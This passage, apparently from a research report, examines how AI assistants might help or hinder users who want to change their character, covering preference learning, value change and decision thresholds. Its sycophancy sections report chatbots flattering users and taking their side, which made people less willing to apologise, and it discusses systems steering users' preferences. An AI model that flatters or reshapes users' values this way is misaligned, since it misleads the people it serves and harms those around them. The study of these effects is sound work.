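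The rule doesn't favour kindness. Suppose the present Maya's ratings for kindness and cunning were swapped and everything else stayed the same.

| Change | Maya now: new life, old life | Maya afterwards: new life, old life | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinder, original ratings | 8, 6 | 7, 5 | Yes |
| More cunning, original ratings | 3, 6 | 9, 4 | No |
| Kinder, altered ratings | 3, 6 | 7, 5 | No |
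| More cunning, altered ratings | 8, 6 | 9, 4 | Yes |

With the altered ratings, the rule allows only cunning. Anyone who thinks the assistant should still refuse, perhaps because Maya's colleagues would suffer, needs a moral reason that isn't in the ratings. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob's example. If we change the story and keep the numbers, the system's influence can seem desirable, so we can't always tell from the mathematics which rule is right. If Maya rated both changes above staying the same, the rule might allow both, and she would still have to choose between them.

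A person's later approval of a choice is weaker evidence that the choice was right than it seems. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there is no risk. She would love the child she conceived now and be glad she hadn't waited. That gladness is no reason to conceive now, because it would come from a bond the choice created.

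Pettigrew argues that we should compare the ratings that the different future Mayas would give their own lives, rather than how a kinder Maya would rate her new and old lives. This is a real challenge to the approval rule, but we can keep the rule if later approval serves only as a check. The reason to help Maya become kinder is then that she wants it now. Her later approval makes it less likely that she is heading, like Derek, for a life she will hate.

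Later approval can mislead even as a check. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, could write a novel that meets her current standards, but writing it would raise her standards and make her wish she hadn't bothered. Becoming kinder might likewise make Maya more aware of the people she hurts. She might then rate her new life 4 and her old, more careless life 5, and the rule would forbid the change even though it would make her a better person by her new standards.

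### What makes a change legitimate?

The approval rule uses only Maya's ratings before and after the change, not what happens in between. Nora Ammann, in *The Value Change Problem*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that kept steering Maya towards kindness after she had thought carefully and changed her mind would be preventing a legitimate change.

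Ammann suggests judging a change by how much the person determined it. Two people might both come to love jazz, one by exploring it freely and the other under pressure, and only the second change would be troubling. By this standard, it matters whether Maya knows what the assistant is doing and can stop or redirect it. But friends, books and employers influence everyone, so self-determination comes in degrees and many cases will be borderline.

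The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test for nudges, which are ways of presenting choices so that people tend to pick a particular option. A nudge passes if the people it affected are happy with both the influence and the resulting decision. Pettigrew, drawing on work by Paul and Sunstein, gives a counterexample in which a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child he firmly does not want. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is happy about it. The government's methods pass the test but seem to violate his autonomy.

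His second-order preferences would not reveal the problem either, because they may have changed too, and he may now prefer being someone who puts his child first. The approval rule does detect the problem here, because he objected beforehand. It would fail if the government first spent a year making him want to adopt. The first rating can protect him only if he gives it before the influence begins.

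Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) raises a different doubt about people's approval of their own lives. Elster argues that people often adjust their wants to what they can get without noticing, like the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He distinguishes these adaptive preferences from desires that people have deliberately tried to shape. If Maya loses the promotion and then comes to believe that she never cared about success and only ever wanted to be kind, her new outlook may be an adaptive preference. It would not be one if she had deliberately set out to care less about success.

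But preferences that adapt to circumstances can be sensible. A runner with a ruined knee may come to love swimming, and the injury would be a strange reason to discount that love. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in 2009. Elster's account gives the assistant a reason to ask Maya again if another promotion comes up, but no reason to dismiss her wish to be kind.

People also change their preferences just by making choices. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that this happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Wishes to be kinder tend to be weak, so Maya's first few kind acts may do much to create the wish they were meant to fulfill. Kanwal and Tran add that schools and health services deliberately shape what people want, often for good reasons. An assistant that avoided all such influence would have to withhold much ordinary help.

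Their January 2026 paper builds on the model with changing reward functions and lets each of their four layers of preference change as the person interacts with an AI system. An aligned system should keep those changes coherent, grounded in good evidence and free of manipulation, and people should endorse them on reflection. This gives the designer more to examine than a single rating, though the layers may still conflict.

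*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey published in August 2026, also treats change over time as a central challenge. It describes a proposal by Klassen and colleagues to judge people's satisfaction over a whole series of interactions instead of one answer at a time. According to the survey, a common idea in this kind of work is that systems should respond to gradual change and not rely on a fixed snapshot of what people want. That would help if Maya changed her mind on her own. But a system could also make her more cunning and then respond faithfully to the preferences that resulted.

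Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly represent a preference about being influenced, so Maya can't tell the system that she wants to become kinder, but not through its flattery. They suggest extending the model by letting reward functions score the move from one cognitive state to another. Maya could then rate becoming kinder through practice 8 and through flattery 2, although she would end up equally kind. The designer would still have to decide whether her earlier or later ratings should count, because after months of flattery she might no longer mind it.

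## What does an AI system learn about character from user feedback?

User feedback mostly shows which replies people like when they read them. It is weaker evidence of who they want to be, because two people with opposite wishes about their own character can give the same feedback. Feedback can also mislead. In recent experiments, people rated chatbots that took their side in a quarrel higher than chatbots that criticised them, even though the supportive chatbots left them less willing to make up with the other person.

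### From two replies to a score

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to help her answer a curt email. It offers a warm draft, A, and a pointed draft, B, and she picks A. Developers collect many such comparisons and fit a reward function that gives every reply a score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the usual assumption, which is that the chance of choosing A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

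P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. It gives A a 50% chance of being picked when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores one point more, and 90% when A scores about 2.2 points more. To fit the model, a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If people picked A in 90 of 100 comparisons with B, the best-fitting gap is ln(90/10), or about 2.2.

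Developers then train the assistant to write replies that score highly. This can turn users' slight preference into a fixed habit in the assistant. If users pick the warm draft over the pointed one 60% of the time, its score is only 0.4 higher. But an assistant that always maximizes its score will write the warm draft every time.

Maya's click doesn't show why she picked A. She may have picked it because it was kind, because it was shorter, or because B had a spelling mistake. The click also doesn't record whom she was writing to, or whether she was glad the next day that she had sent the warm draft. It doesn't show that she liked either draft, since adding ten points to both scores would fit her choice equally well.

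### Kind at home, sharp at work

Suppose Maya picks the kind reply 90% of the time when she writes to family and 10% of the time with colleagues. The table shows what a model would infer from different sets of her choices if it didn't know who she was writing to.

| Choices in the data | How often she picks the kind reply | Fitted gap in favour of kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Home only | 90% | 2.2 |
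| Work only | 10% | −2.2 |
| Home and work equally | 50% | 0 |
| Four from home for each one from work | 74% | 1.0 |

With equal amounts of data from home and work, the model would score Maya as indifferent, the same as someone who tossed a coin every time, although she has two strong preferences. With more data from home, the model would infer a mild preference for kindness everywhere, and an assistant that acted on it would give her the wrong draft for nine out of ten emails to colleagues.

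Reward functions for chatbots usually score a reply together with the conversation before it, so a model could learn the difference if Maya mentioned her sister or her manager, but not if she only pasted in a message and asked for an answer.

Even a model that separated home from work perfectly would have learned only her first-order preferences, and not whether she was content with them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the model's input, such as the setting, the day of the week, the identity of the person choosing, or a passing error of judgement. People who reverse their moral judgements within days, as many did in the kidney study, would add hidden context.

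Hidden context does little harm when it affects all replies equally. If Maya is sometimes careless, but equally so about every kind of reply, the fitted scores should still rank the replies correctly on average. The ranking can be wrong when the context affects some replies more than others, as it does with kindness at home and at work.

In that case, the model ranks replies by their Borda count, a term from voting theory for the average share of comparisons that a reply wins against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data in which every pair of replies comes up equally often. The resulting ranking can be odd. Suppose 60% of Maya's requests come from home, where she ranks a kind draft first, a shrewd one second and a blunt one last. The other 40% come from work, where she ranks shrewd first, blunt second and kind last.

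| Draft | Wins against kind | Wins against shrewd | Wins against blunt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Shrewd | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blunt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Maya prefers the kind draft to the shrewd one in most of her requests, but the shrewd draft gets the highest score because she always prefers it to the blunt one. Without the blunt drafts, the kind draft would have scored highest. A developer who used these scores to measure Maya's character would get a result that depends partly on a draft she never ranks first.

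Comparisons also don't record how strongly someone prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The minority who needed the grant lose far more than the majority gain. One person's feedback can have the same problem. If Maya slightly prefers sharp replies for most requests but would be mortified to send one to her mother, a count of her choices would favour sharpness. No method can always recover her average preference from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

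Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a range of scores to each reply instead of a single number. They tried this on a dataset in which people had judged some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two sets. Developers can take a low figure like that as a sign that the scores also depend on something besides the replies. A wide range of scores for kind drafts would be a reason to ask Maya about them, but it would not show that her preferences differed between home and work.

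### What people want and how they err

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a person's actions reflect what she wants. Suppose an observer has watched Maya for years and can predict exactly when she will take the credit for shared work. The observer still can't tell from her behaviour whether she wants the credit or keeps giving in to a temptation she would like to resist.

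They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which describes how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes. Any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. The table gives four explanations that could all fit Maya's behaviour exactly.

| What Maya wants | How she turns it into action |
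|---|---|
| To take the credit | She does what gets her what she wants |
| Not to take the credit | She always does the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She acts in the same way whatever she wants |
| To share the credit | She is mostly sensible but gives in when her manager is watching |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program that describes what Maya does needs only a little extra code to add that she wants to do exactly that, exactly the opposite, or nothing at all. They argue, but don't prove, that the realistic explanation in the last row would need many more details, such as how tempting the credit is and which situations weaken her resolve. They do show that any explanation has a mirror image of about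 the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and plans in reverse. The proof assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short.

More observation would not help either, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows everything Maya would do. The observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People routinely infer what others want, and their conclusions often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

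The shared assumptions easily rule out an explanation in which Maya always does the opposite of what she wants. They are less help in choosing between the first and last rows, because a sensible person could believe either. Observers may side with whatever they approve of, as in the experiments on the true self. Someone who admires generosity may call her credit-taking a lapse, while someone who admires ambition may say that of her guilt about it. The impossibility result matters most in cases like this, where the competing explanations are all plausible.

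Economists have the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares their methods with those of AI researchers and notes that the two fields make different assumptions to deal with it. Sometimes the goal is obvious enough to assume. For example, researchers can assume that a player who is serving wants to win the game, and then work out what the player believes about each kind of serve. They can't assume Maya's goal, because that is what's in question.

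Her beliefs may also be biased. She might keep choosing sharp replies because they work well in her office, or because she remembers only the times they worked. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that observation alone cannot distinguish a biased user from an unbiased one whose environment offers rewards on a different scale, and proposes interventions that would make the two users behave differently.

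People's preferences are also harder to infer while they are still learning. Maya, for example, may not yet know how her colleagues react when she is generous. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), if we assume only that a learner's average shortfall from the best possible result eventually disappears, we can infer which action the learner likes best in each situation, but in general nothing more. We might learn that Maya likes sharing the credit best, but not whether she would rather take all of it or give it all away. Stronger assumptions about how she learns would allow stronger conclusions.

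### Impulses and considered wishes

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what happens when a well-meaning online platform mistakes users' impulses for what they want. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl to please the guest, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

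In their model, a user reads one item after another. If an item appeals to the user's impulsive side, "system 1", the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side, "system 2", decides whether to continue. After each item there is a chance that the user has had enough, and from then on further items only waste time.

Suppose Maya reads posts about office rivalries. Each post she wants to read is worth 2 to her, and reading any post takes time worth 1. The table uses invented figures to apply the model to four versions of the feed. The chance that a post grips her impulsive side is 50% in the first two versions, 80% in the third and 90% in the fourth.

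| Feed | Posts she wants, on average | Posts she reads after she has had enough | Total read | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More worthwhile | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| More gripping | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More gripping still | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

The more worthwhile feed and the more gripping feed both raise her reading from six posts to nine, but the first makes her better off and the second makes her worse off. A platform that counted only posts read would treat them as equal successes. She would read the last feed longest if she opened it, but in the model her considered side foresees this, so she stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly quit.

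Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that a person's considered preferences are their actual ones. That assumption is reasonable for eating potato chips but more doubtful for character. Daniel, the manager who wanted to become ruthless, may have had an impulse that was wiser than that considered wish.

### Assuming how people err, or asking them

Some assumption about error is unavoidable, so researchers have tested how well different ones work. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) used simulated people with five kinds of bias. Systems that tried to learn the bias from behaviour generally chose better actions for the simulated person than systems that wrongly assumed the person was perfectly rational or made random mistakes. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found that, under certain conditions, small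 errors in the model of the person led to only small errors in the inferred reward function. This is encouraging for tasks in which people roughly agree on what a mistake is. But researchers can check the result in a simulation because they decided what the simulated person wants, and they have no such answer to check against for Maya.

Another approach gives some choices less weight. Many models multiply the gap between two replies' scores by a "rationality" number before applying the logistic function. If that number is 1, a gap of 2.2 gives a 90% chance that the person chooses the higher-scoring reply. If it is 0.5, the chance falls to 75%, so a single choice is weaker evidence of what the person prefers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues against using one fixed number for all feedback, because people's biases are systematic. Adjusting the number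 where a language model detected bias improved the learned reward function, even when the detection was imperfect.

The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism when a language model overrules people's explicit choices. The risk is greater for character than for facts. If a system discounted Maya's sharp choices at work as biased, it would be assuming its own conclusion that she wanted to be kind.

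Developers can also ask people what they want and use the answers as data. If Maya says she wishes she shared the credit more often, it becomes more plausible that she gives in to temptation. Her statement isn't conclusive, because even the order of the questions can change such answers. It is still useful, because people's statements and choices are often wrong for different reasons. She may overstate her generosity to look good, and click on a sharp reply because she is angry. If her statements and choices agree despite these different pressures, both are more believable.

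### Flattery that people rate highly

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an October 2025 preprint, tested its effects in two experiments with 1,604 American participants. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 participants.

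In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as one about leaving somebody out, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly instructed the chatbot to treat each person's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and unacceptable. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute taken from an online forum and read a reply that either took their side or didn't.

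| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher with sycophancy | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the live chat, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

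The researchers measured willingness to repair by averaging participants' ratings of three statements: that they should apologise, that they should do something to make things better, and that they should change something about themselves so that it wouldn't happen again. The last is close to a change goal. Sycophancy may therefore have weakened people's wish to change their character, but the average doesn't show how much of the effect came from the third statement.

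These experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral chatbot, so the difference could be due to flattery making people less willing to apologise, criticism making them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Some participants in the live chat may also have been in the right, and for them being less willing to apologise would not have been a mistake.

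*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which gave several points of view without taking sides. The paper reports five studies with 3,075 participants in all. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This suggests that criticism may account for part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found. The two findings don't contradict each other, though, because blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise.

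In the longest of the five studies, 1,364 people either used no chatbot or discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot said that it understood them better, that the conversations helped more, and that they were more likely to act on its advice. Its advice was less prosocial and more focused on the user than the other chatbots' advice. By the end, these users were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), though they spent about as much time with other people.

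### A taste for flattery or a wish to be less kind?

In another of the five studies, 500 people described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. They then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

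The reasons these people gave suggest that most of them didn't want to become less considerate, although a crude application of revealed preference would conclude that they did. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People can't always identify the causes of their own choices, but these answers give no sign that they were looking for permission to behave badly.

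Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also didn't know what the chatbot might do to them, and they often described sycophantic chatbots as objective, fair or honest. Someone who picks the sweeter of two drinks without knowing how much sugar is in it hasn't shown a wish to gain weight. Similarly, people who choose a flattering reply show a preference for its effects on their character only if they know about those effects.

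The choices reveal more than a taste for friendliness. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the reply separately from its verdict. A warmer tone had no clear effect on ratings of quality, while a favourable verdict raised them. People seem to like hearing that they were right. This could get in the way of becoming kinder, even though it isn't a wish to be less kind, because people who feel sure they behaved well have little reason to change.

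A better test would be to offer people two equally sympathetic replies, one that took their side and one that asked how the other person saw the quarrel, and to tell them that the first might make them less likely to apologise. If most people still chose the first, that would be some evidence that they cared less about making up with the other person than about feeling they were right.

Preference learning does not make this distinction. If users compared these replies in the usual way, the flattering ones would score higher, and developers who trained on those scores would make the assistant more flattering for everyone, including the 45% who preferred a different chatbot. The feedback also comes from people the reply has already influenced, so it rewards the system for winning them over, as a reward function that changes with the user would.

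### Feeds that follow what people say

Social media companies usually rank posts by what people click on, share or reply to. Several research groups have tried ranking them by what people say they want instead. The evidence concerns reading habits, not character, but it shows how much better asking people about their preferences can work than inferring them from behavior.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports an early test on Twitter that compared the platform's own ranking with rankings based on users' stated preferences. A modified version of the stated-preference ranking greatly reduced posts that were hostile to the other political side, without showing people more posts from their own side. But people can ask for flattery as well as click on it, and the researchers warn that following stated preferences might show people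 more of what they already believe. They also had only about twenty posts per user to rank.

Later work asked people for more detail. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built new feeds from interviews about what participants wanted to see. Participants preferred the new feed 40% of the time and the standard one 38% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining 22%. They strongly liked more of the new feeds than the standard ones, but also strongly disliked more of them. The interview worked best for people with distinct wishes they hadn't managed to communicate otherwise. Similarly, an interview about character might help Maya if she has a definite idea of who she wants to be, but it might do little, or even some harm, if she has to make up her answers.

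Some researchers use stated values instead of stated tastes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) ranked posts from people's own Twitter feeds by values that a questionnaire had identified as important to them. The researchers asked 141 participants which of two feeds contained more content reflecting a particular value. This tests whether people can recognise one of their values in a feed, but not whether they enjoy the feed or whether, for example, reading about kindness makes them kinder.

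The size of the gap between what people say and what they do depends on how researchers measure it. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults spent one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among the posts to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content one coin or none. Someone who engaged with one such post out of eight (12.5%) and gave it one coin out of ten (10%) would therefore count as having a gap, even though the two shares are nearly the same. Dividing coins is still a good method for questions about character, because it forces trade-offs that rating scales leave out.

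Changes that improve people's relations with others may also be slightly unpleasant for them. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the researchers' own account of a field experiment on social media ranking, reports that their changes slightly increased users' trust in other people but made their experience slightly worse. Users' well-being did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that reading more about the other political side may be dispiriting. If they had kept only the changes that users enjoyed, they might have dropped the ones that increased trust.

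### Whether people stand by their choices

Kleinberg and colleagues note that many people seem to regret the time they spend on online platforms, and that those who stop using social media for an experiment don't appear less happy and are sometimes happier. People's later judgment of a product is therefore separate evidence from how much they use it. Similarly, users may rate an AI system's advice highly at first and think worse of it later.

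The sycophancy experiments came close to measuring whether people still think a chatbot's replies are good once they know its stance was assigned in advance. Cheng and colleagues told participants this after the live chat, and explained that the stance wasn't a real judgement of what they had done. But participants had already rated the chatbot, and they didn't rate it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may shift when sycophancy becomes visible, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

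Maya's assistant could ask her a week later whether she was glad she had sent the pointed email, but a yes would still be hard to interpret. If the email had helped her win the promotion, she might be delighted with the result but uneasy about how she had treated her colleague. The assistant would need to ask about each separately.

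## What may a system do with a wish to change character?

An assistant can reasonably help someone change their character if the person has asked for the change, would probably endorse it on reflection, and can easily stop. It needs stronger evidence when the change would also have downsides for other people. When the evidence about what the person wants conflicts, asking is often better than guessing, although questions take time and can influence the answers.

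### Five ways to respond to Maya

Suppose Maya asks for tactics against her colleague on Thursday, and her assistant still has records of her wish on Monday to be kinder and of the drafts she has picked at work, most of which are sharp. The assistant could follow any of five policies.

| Policy | The assistant's response on Thursday |
|---|---|
| Do what each request asks | It suggests tactics |
| Follow the stated long-term wish | It steers her towards being considerate to her colleague |
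| Follow past choices | It suggests the sharp approach she has usually picked |
| Ask when the evidence conflicts | It asks whether she meant "kinder" to include him |
| Decline to shape character | It helps her list her achievements but won't advise her on how to treat him |

An assistant that does what Maya asks each time treats her as the authority on what she needs that day. She can read the tactics and ignore them, and the assistant doesn't have to guess at her deeper wishes. But small requests add up. If she asks for help against rivals every week and mentions kindness twice a year, the assistant will spend nearly all its effort on making her someone she says she doesn't want to be.

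Following her stated long-term wish would avoid this and give weight to what she said when she wasn't thinking about the promotion. But she may have said it because of a quarrel, and may never have meant it to cover a rival. The policy is worst when the assistant doesn't tell her it is applying it. If the assistant gives her gentle tactics and lets her think they are the most effective, she may lose the promotion without learning why the advice was so mild.

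Past choices are harder to fake than statements, and they would show the assistant how Maya usually behaves at work. But people who want to change want to stop making those choices, so an assistant that followed them could never help a blunt person become gentler.

Asking leaves the decision to Maya and is the policy most likely to reveal that her wishes are compatible. It works badly if she has a meeting in ten minutes, or if the assistant asks so often that she agrees to anything to stop the questions.

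A sensible policy is that the assistant doesn't set out to change Maya's character unless she has asked it to. A broader policy of never shaping character would avoid deliberate manipulation, but the assistant would have to refuse Maya's request on Monday for help in becoming kinder, which a friend or therapist would gladly accept. It would also still influence her, because any help with an email to a colleague makes some ways of treating him easier than others.

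### When to act and when to ask

A little arithmetic helps to show which policy suits which occasion. Let p be the probability that Maya would endorse the assistant's help on reflection. Suppose that the help is worth 4 to her if she would endorse it and costs her 6 if she would not, compared with doing nothing. The expected value of acting is

4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6,

which is positive when p is greater than 0.6. If acting would also certainly cost other people 1, the expected value falls to 10p − 7, and p has to exceed 0.7. More generally, with a gain G, a loss L and a cost to others c, the assistant should act only if

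p > (L + c) / (G + L).

When the loss to others reaches 4, the threshold is 1. Even if Maya were certain to endorse the help, other people would lose as much as she gained. The formula assumes that her gains can make up for their losses, but many people would reject that assumption for serious wrongs such as fraud. For those wrongs, refusing outright is better than raising the threshold.

If Maya can easily undo what the assistant does, a mistake does her less harm. Saving a draft is easier to undo than sending it, and a goal that expires after a month is easier to undo than a permanent note. If this lowers the loss from 6 to 2, the threshold for acting falls from 0.6 to 0.33. But deleting the goal "be tougher" wouldn't erase the habits Maya had formed in six months of practice, or restore the reputation of a colleague she had undermined.

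Asking is worthwhile when the answer could change what the assistant does. Suppose the time and irritation of a question count as a loss of 1 for Maya, she answers correctly, and the assistant acts only if she says yes. Asking is then worth 4p − 1, which is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.25 and better than acting straight away when p is below about 0.83. The table shows how these limits change with different invented figures.

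| Situation | Loss if she wouldn't endorse it | Cost to others | Cost of asking | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 6 | 0 | 1 | p below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |
| Other people bear a cost | 6 | 1 | 1 | below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.86 | above 0.86 |
| Easy to undo | 2 | 0 | 1 | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.50 | above 0.50 |
| Bad moment to ask | 6 | 0 | 2 | below 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.67 | above 0.67 |
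| Easy to undo, bad moment to ask | 2 | 0 | 2 | below 0.33 | Never | above 0.33 |

With the original figures, asking is best over more than half the range of p, so the assistant rarely needs to estimate p precisely. In the last row, it should try something and let Maya correct it.

Maya's answers may also be wrong. If one answer in five is wrong and the other figures stay the same, asking is the best option only when p is between 0.50 and 0.68. A careless question can therefore be worse than not asking, especially if she tends to agree with whatever the assistant suggests.

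The assistant has no formula for calculating p from what it knows about Maya, but it can use the five tests set out at the start to raise or lower its estimate. The estimate should rise if she expresses the same wish in different words a month later and has given up an evening a week for it, but hardly at all if she repeats the wish after the assistant has spent weeks praising every message she softened.

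### Helping people say what they want

People often have only a rough idea of what they want until someone asks about details. *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, in which an AI interviewer helped people design their own feeds, compares this with the work of librarians, who treat a reader's first request as provisional and ask questions until they understand what the reader wants. One participant wanted news about "my community", which only the interview established as northeast Ohio, and a wish to be "kinder" is at least as vague.

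Published versions of the study differ on how well the interviews worked. One reports the near tie described in the previous section. The conference version reports a clearer result from an experiment with 400 people, who all began by describing the feed they wanted. About half then had the interview, and 48% of them preferred the feed based on it, while 29% preferred the feed based on their first description. The others rewrote their description using written advice on what to consider, and 33% of them preferred the new feed, while 28% preferred the old one. The written advice evidently helped less than being asked follow-up questions.

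The interviewer first asked what the feed was for, then which topics belonged in it, and then what the posts should be like. After each answer, participants rated the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. An assistant could question Maya in a similar order. It could ask what she hopes will be different once she is kinder, then whether she also wants to be kinder to a rival who takes credit for her work, and then how much it would matter to her if she lost the promotion because she was kinder. It could store her answers in her own words, with the date and her rating, instead of only the note "wants to be kinder".

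The interviews also seem to have changed what people wanted. Participants who were interviewed rated even the feed based on their first description lower than the other participants rated theirs. The researchers suggest that the questions made the interviewed participants more demanding. Questions about kindness might likewise leave Maya less satisfied with herself, which could be useful if she has been too easy on herself but harmful otherwise.

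Too much detail also caused problems. Some participants found the feeds from the interviews repetitive, and some requests were so specific that few posts matched them. If Maya decides in advance how she will treat every kind of colleague, she may have rules that fit none of the situations she meets. She also can't compare two versions of herself side by side, as participants did with the feeds. She would probably learn more from a trial of a week or two than from a longer interview.

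### Programmes in which people choose the trait

Psychologists already run programmes that help people change traits they have chosen to work on. Participants in the smartphone coaching trial described earlier knew what the programme was for and when it would end. In the programme that Stieger and colleagues studied, other people noticed the effects as well as the participants.

A general-purpose assistant usually starts from something much less definite, such as a remark in conversation. It could turn the remark into an explicit offer: "Would you like to try four weeks of exercises in being more patient with your team?" If Maya says no, the assistant learns that she wasn't asking for coaching, and if she says yes, she knows what it is trying to do and can stop it. The offer should also mention likely side effects, since Hudson's kindness exercises also made students less manipulative.

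The trial let participants choose to become less agreeable, which is a precedent for letting people change in ways that their families and colleagues may not welcome. The one change the researchers excluded, an increase in negative emotionality, would have harmed mainly the participants. But the trial did not offer to make anyone more cunning, so it doesn't settle what an assistant should do when someone wants to use the change against a rival.

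### Should kindness and cunning get the same treatment?

One argument for neutrality is that adults are entitled to decide what sort of people to be. Maya doesn't need permission to become a tougher negotiator any more than she does to become a nurse. Designers also have reason to distrust their sense that her kind wish is more authentic, since people tend to regard whatever they approve of in someone as part of that person's true self.

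The number of users strengthens this argument. A mentor who prefers gentleness may influence a few dozen people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, refers to systems that interact with hundreds of millions of people. If one such system nudged everyone towards gentleness, it would also nudge those who already give in too easily, and some of them might stay in bad jobs or marriages as a result.

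One argument against neutrality is that Maya's colleague has not agreed to anything. He loses little or nothing if the assistant wrongly helps her become kinder, but if it wrongly helps her become ruthless, he may lose a promotion he deserved and has no way to correct the mistake. Cunning also benefits people partly at others' expense. If both rivals get equally good tactics from their assistants, still only one of them will get the promotion, and they may trust each other less afterwards.

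The decision rule can accommodate both sides because it counts harm to other people but gives no weight to kindness as such. Helping Maya to undermine her colleague would do others serious harm, so it needs a strong justification or deserves a refusal, whereas helping her to stop apologising in meetings would do almost none. Kindness can harm others too, for instance if a hospital manager becomes so forgiving that she stops reporting dangerous mistakes. An assistant that applied the same rule to every wish would therefore help people become kinder more often, but only because kindness usually harms fewer people.

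Those harms are hard to estimate when the wish is for a general trait. Nobody can predict whom a slightly more cunning Maya will hurt or protect over the next ten years. A plan of Maya's against a particular person is much easier to judge, because the assistant knows what she intends to do and to whom.

### Teaching skill without exploitation

A middle position would let an assistant teach strategic skill but not help with exploitation, the same distinction that matters for measuring Machiavellianism. The assistant could teach Maya to anticipate objections, build alliances and choose the right moment to present her work. It would refuse to help her spread a rumour or fake a friendship to find out her colleague's plans.

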